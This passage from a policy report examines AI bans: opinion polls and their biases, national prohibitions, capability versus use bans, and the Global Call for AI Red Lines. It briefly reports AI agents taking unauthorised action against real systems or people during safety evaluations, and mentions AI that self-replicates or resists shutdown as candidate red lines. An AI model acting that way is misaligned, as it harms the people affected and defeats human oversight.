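| Autonomous weapons | 61% across 28 countries | Opposition to their use in war |
| Deepfakes in campaign advertisements | More than 80% of US voters | Support for a ban on this use |
| Police facial recognition | 27% of US adults | Belief that widespread use is bad for society |
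| Children and technology | 90% of Americans | Wish to put child safety before industry growth |

Each pollster asked a different question, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, support for an actual ban is highest when it covers a narrow, harmful use. People are also reluctant to ban useful automation. In a June 2026 poll by The Argument, a US magazine, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI.

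Outside the US and Britain, there is less evidence about support for bans than about support for regulation in general. The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones did, so people in countries such as India or Nigeria may not share Americans' support for limits.

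### How much weight the answers can bear

Many of these polls come from groups with a stake in the result, such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign for bans on superintelligence. A sponsor can influence a poll through its choice of questions. Demand Progress, a progressive US campaign group, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September 2025. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) lists a question on whether people could soon use AI dangerously, with biological weapons and blackmail among the examples. The next question listed is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 79% of voters said yes. If people answered the questions in that order, many would have had biological weapons in mind when they reached the second one.

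More neutral wording tends to lower support without eliminating it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 about a pause on some AI development, 51% supported it, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's versions of the question. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the difference. The surveys by Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, none of which campaigns on AI, also found public concern about it.

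How a survey recruits respondents can also affect its results. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit their panels by random selection from the population, while the AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had signed up to take online surveys. Weighting can correct for differences in age or party, but not for everything that makes someone join such a panel. The published margin of error doesn't account for this selection bias or for the effects of question wording. In the institute's main example, the wording effect was 42 points, ten times the stated margin.

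All three of the AI Policy Institute's statements about controlling AI received at least 82% agreement. Acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with almost any reasonable statement, may have raised those figures. A pollster could measure the bias by asking half the sample about the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans without first proving they can control it. If 30% agreed with that, the original 82% would be much weaker evidence of public support.

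People can also support several proposals that compete in practice. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both. These views can be consistent, because slow development could follow a pause. But the 64% figure doesn't show how many people would choose a pause over regulation.

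Survey answers also depend on a definition respondents have just read, because most people have never had to decide what "superhuman AI" means. The same poll tested respondents on what current AI can do, and only 24% got at least 12 of the 16 answers right. Ignorance does not explain the opposition, though, because 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was safe, or never, compared with 49% of low scorers. Among people who worked on AI or machine learning, however, 52% supported unrestricted development.

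Finally, people may hold an opinion about AI without caring much about it. In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their everyday lives. That has probably changed since, but many opinions are still unsettled. Annenberg compared the same people's answers about data centres in the spring and summer of 2026 and found a correlation of 0.55 (1 would be a perfect match), so a person's first answer only moderately predicted their answer four months later.

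Politicians have little reason to act on opinions that voters hold weakly. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Before the November elections, Mousicos wrote that fears about AI could influence who controlled Congress. Afterwards, the news outlet Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

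## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Public opinion alone does not decide which bans become law. Most people surveyed oppose autonomous weapons, yet no treaty bans them. The table compares the main cases on factors other than public opinion. It lists a ban as a use prohibition if the ban depends on a tool's purpose, because a tool with the same abilities but a different purpose stays legal.

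| Case | What is forbidden | Type | Legitimate activity caught | How a breach is found | Legal force | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Making or keeping germs or toxins for hostile purposes | Use | Almost none | Defectors and spies, as there are no inspections | Treaty with 189 members | None openly, though the US has resisted inspections |
| Open release of models with dangerous biological abilities | Publishing the weights | Capability | Medical research that relies on open models | Tests before release | None | Companies that favour open weights, such as Nvidia |
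| Social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Selling or using such systems | Use | Burnout screening | Complaints and investigations | EU law | Few, though some researchers want clearer exemptions |
| Live facial recognition by police | Scanning public places, with three exceptions | Use | Searches for ordinary suspects | Registration, court approval and complaints | EU law | National governments, until they won the exceptions |
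| Companion chatbots for children | Offering them to anyone under 18 | Use | Homework help and anonymous use by adults | Checks on companies' age controls | Bill passed by New York's legislature, federal bill pending | Digital rights groups and some think tanks |
| Nudifiers and generators of child abuse images | Selling purpose-built tools, or general ones without safeguards | Use for the first, capability for the second | Lawful nudity and safety testing | Product tests and complaints | EU law | Digital rights groups, over the wording |
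| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that target people or behave unpredictably | Capability | Guarding a border or a base | Wreckage and intercepted signals, rarely conclusive | None | The United States, Russia and Israel |
| Superintelligence | Developing it | Capability | Research on powerful general-purpose models | Tracking chips and inspecting data centres | None | The US and British governments |

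### Reasonable bans and agreed bans

A ban is easier to justify if it prevents a lot of harm, it stops little legitimate activity, breaches can be detected, and no milder rule would work as well. A ban on programs built to make sexual images of children does well by these standards, although police will struggle to find a copy that someone keeps at home. A ban on releasing models with dangerous biological abilities could prevent far more harm, but it would hinder some medical research, and nobody knows how much the models help an attacker.

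A ban is easier to agree on when the governments that must accept it have little to lose. The states that gave up biological weapons lost little, and no government's security depends on nudifiers. But the states that would lose most from a ban on autonomous weapons can also block a treaty. Lawmakers can sometimes get round such opposition by weakening the ban, as the EU did with its exceptions for facial recognition.

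A ban can therefore be popular with legislators and still have serious flaws. New York's legislature voted unanimously to keep companion chatbots from children, even though a homework assistant can play the same role and adults would have to prove their age. Much of the burden falls on those adults, but it is small for each of them, so few have a reason to fight the bill.

The two-tier proposal on autonomous weapons would leave ships' defensive guns legal, which removes the most obvious objection to a ban, but the United States and Russia still reject binding rules. Neither their opposition nor the unanimous vote for New York's bill is evidence of how reasonable or well designed a proposal is.

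### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

National rules elsewhere follow a similar pattern. For their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills from 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They left out the United States and China to study places without a frontier developer.

Five researchers searched official sources using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They kept only texts that dealt with general-purpose AI, a type of it such as generative AI, or harms specific to it. For each prohibition, they recorded its target (a use, a capability or an outcome), its legal force, whether it was absolute or conditional, and whether it named a way to detect a breach. An AI model proposed many of these classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original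 text. When a complete search found nothing, the team recorded that as a result.

The team excluded military and national security rules because governments often keep them secret and any count would be incomplete. The results therefore do not cover autonomous weapons.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the data, 90 target a use and only 24 target a capability. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or roughly five rules. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of the 24 capability prohibitions, and almost all of its rules in the data are non-binding.

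More than half of the 127 prohibitions (56%) specify no way of detecting a breach. Those that do mostly rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14% of them, or about eight, identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans specify a detection method less often than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying none. Many absolute bans are in criminal law, where this matters less because police can investigate a crime without a clause telling them to. But police usually start from a victim or a complaint, and there is neither when a system has a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

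Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. No prohibition sets a capability threshold, although the EU and South Korea use thresholds for training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's.

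### Why the bans gather where they do

Schwab and colleagues found that most prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights. They attribute this to existing law in these areas, which already forbids the underlying conduct, identifies who has to obey and provides for enforcement. Legislators can cover the AI version with an amendment, whereas a ban on a capability needs a new legal framework. Britain's offence concerning tools for making child abuse images fits this explanation because it extends older law on such images.

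The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nearly all of these countries have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges them to ban biological weapons at home, and hacking is a crime in most of the world. Legislators therefore had existing law to amend in both areas, yet the mapping found only one prohibition related to biological weapons and none related to hacking.

Legislators may have seen no need to amend laws that already cover crimes committed with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers commits the same crime as any other hacker. Laws on intimate images, by contrast, often assumed a real photograph, so a fake one could be legal. On this view, legislators act where AI opens a gap in the law. It is then less alarming that the mapping found only one prohibition on weapons of mass destruction, because it leaves out general laws that do not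 deal with AI. These countries prohibit using AI to make a biological weapon, but their laws almost never forbid releasing a model that could help someone make one.

Another possible reason is that countries without a frontier developer have little power over how companies train models, so they regulate the platforms, banks and public offices that use those models. However, the United States has most of the leading developers and has not banned capabilities either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

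Visible victims probably also matter. Some of the politicians who voted on the EU's nudifier ban had themselves been victims of nudifiers, while no known epidemic has involved AI. The counting method affects the totals too. The researchers normally made one record per section of a text, so a law with many narrow bans counts for more than a law with one sweeping ban. To check for another bias, they removed twelve texts that defined only a type of AI, such as generative AI, and the overall pattern remained.

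### Testing an ability or policing a use

Hacking illustrates each type of ban. One law could forbid companies from releasing a model that can break into a typical hospital network by itself. Another could forbid anyone from using a model to break into a network without the owner's permission.

A tester can check the first rule before release, because the ability depends on the model and the software around it, and both already exist. The tester builds a copy of a hospital network, gives the model some tools and counts how often it gets in. The second rule can't be tested this way, because it depends on who will use the model and whether they have permission. A blackmailer and a security firm hired by the hospital may type the same instructions. The second rule can sometimes be enforced before any damage is done, because a company that runs a closed model may notice an attack in progress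 and cut off the user, but only after somebody has started to misuse the model.

Testing cannot prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails 100 break-in attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. At an assumed $100 per attempt, this would cost $300,000, which a frontier company can easily afford.

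Lack of time is a bigger problem. Testers need time to find the tools and instructions that bring out a model's full ability, but Schwab and colleagues note that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks. The tests themselves can also do harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

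A capability ban does the most harm to lawful users. The security firm would lose a model that could find weaknesses in the hospital's network before a criminal did. An exemption for such firms would help, but someone would have to decide which firms qualify.

A use ban lets a company keep its model, but the company has to monitor everyone's conversations to enforce the ban. Suppose a million people use a closed model for computer work and 100 of them plan an attack. If the company's monitoring catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the company stops 90 attackers but also flags about 1,000 innocent people, who make up more than nine in ten of those flagged.

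| | Capability ban | Use ban |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before release | Once someone starts to misuse the model |
| Lawful users affected | Everyone who needs the ability | About 1,000 people wrongly flagged |
| Attackers it fails to stop | Those who can get another model | 10 if the model is closed, perhaps all 100 if its weights are open |
| Main running cost | Repeated tests as models and tools improve | Constant monitoring and police work |

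For ordinary hacking, banning the use seems better than banning the model, because a hospital can often restore its files from backups and the models are very useful to defenders. The case for banning the model is stronger when the harm can't be reversed or the weights are open, because even a few successful attackers may then be too many. Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches, as the EU did when it let general image generators stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards.

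Few governments are ready to enforce a capability ban. The mapping found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, 90 of which provide for self-assessment. Only two mention testing for uplift, and only six are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

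The best-known campaign for an international agreement on such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

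The campaign reports that the same six areas of concern came up in every one of its workshops:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour having some, and naming an area of concern doesn't specify what to ban. "Children's safety" could mean banning generators of abuse images, which few people oppose, or keeping children away from companion chatbots, which even people who want to protect children disagree about.

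The campaign gives examples of possible rules, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation or that nobody can immediately shut down. But it does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its signatories therefore agree that some AI should be prohibited, but have not agreed exactly which systems.

It is more specific about enforcement, recommending that a treaty contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body could check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. An earlier statement by scientists from several countries, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, put the burden on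 developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines.

Schwab and colleagues calculate that only 43% of the existing legal prohibitions they found fall within the campaign's six areas. Eight of the EU's binding bans, including those on face scraping and live facial recognition, fall outside these areas, although the campaign lists mass surveillance among its examples. The finding is inconvenient for the campaign, which makes it more credible coming from a team that includes an employee of The Future Society.

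The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". So far, national laws overlap more on manipulation and children than on catastrophic risks. A treaty on those risks is still possible, because states sometimes accept an international ban first and change their own laws afterwards, as the 1972 treaty required.

### What the campaign has achieved

The campaign hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines. All 193 member states could take part, but Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at a later discussion found the talks abstract. The next session is not until May 2027.

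The campaign had also suggested that the UN's new scientific panel describe a consensus on red lines. In its first report, the panel declined to recommend policies because its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, thought doing so would politicise its evidence. Both chairs had signed the call.

Support within the UN has grown since then. In September its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At that meeting the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

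Governments and companies have been more willing to make promises about testing. On 9 November, a group of governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*. A ban based on capabilities would need this kind of testing, but the testing does not itself prohibit any model. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These principles are also developers' pledges and are not backed by a treaty.

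The campaign's minimum goal for the end of 2026 was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. On 23 November António Guterres was still urging states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. Even if they meet that schedule, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it need not prohibit anything.
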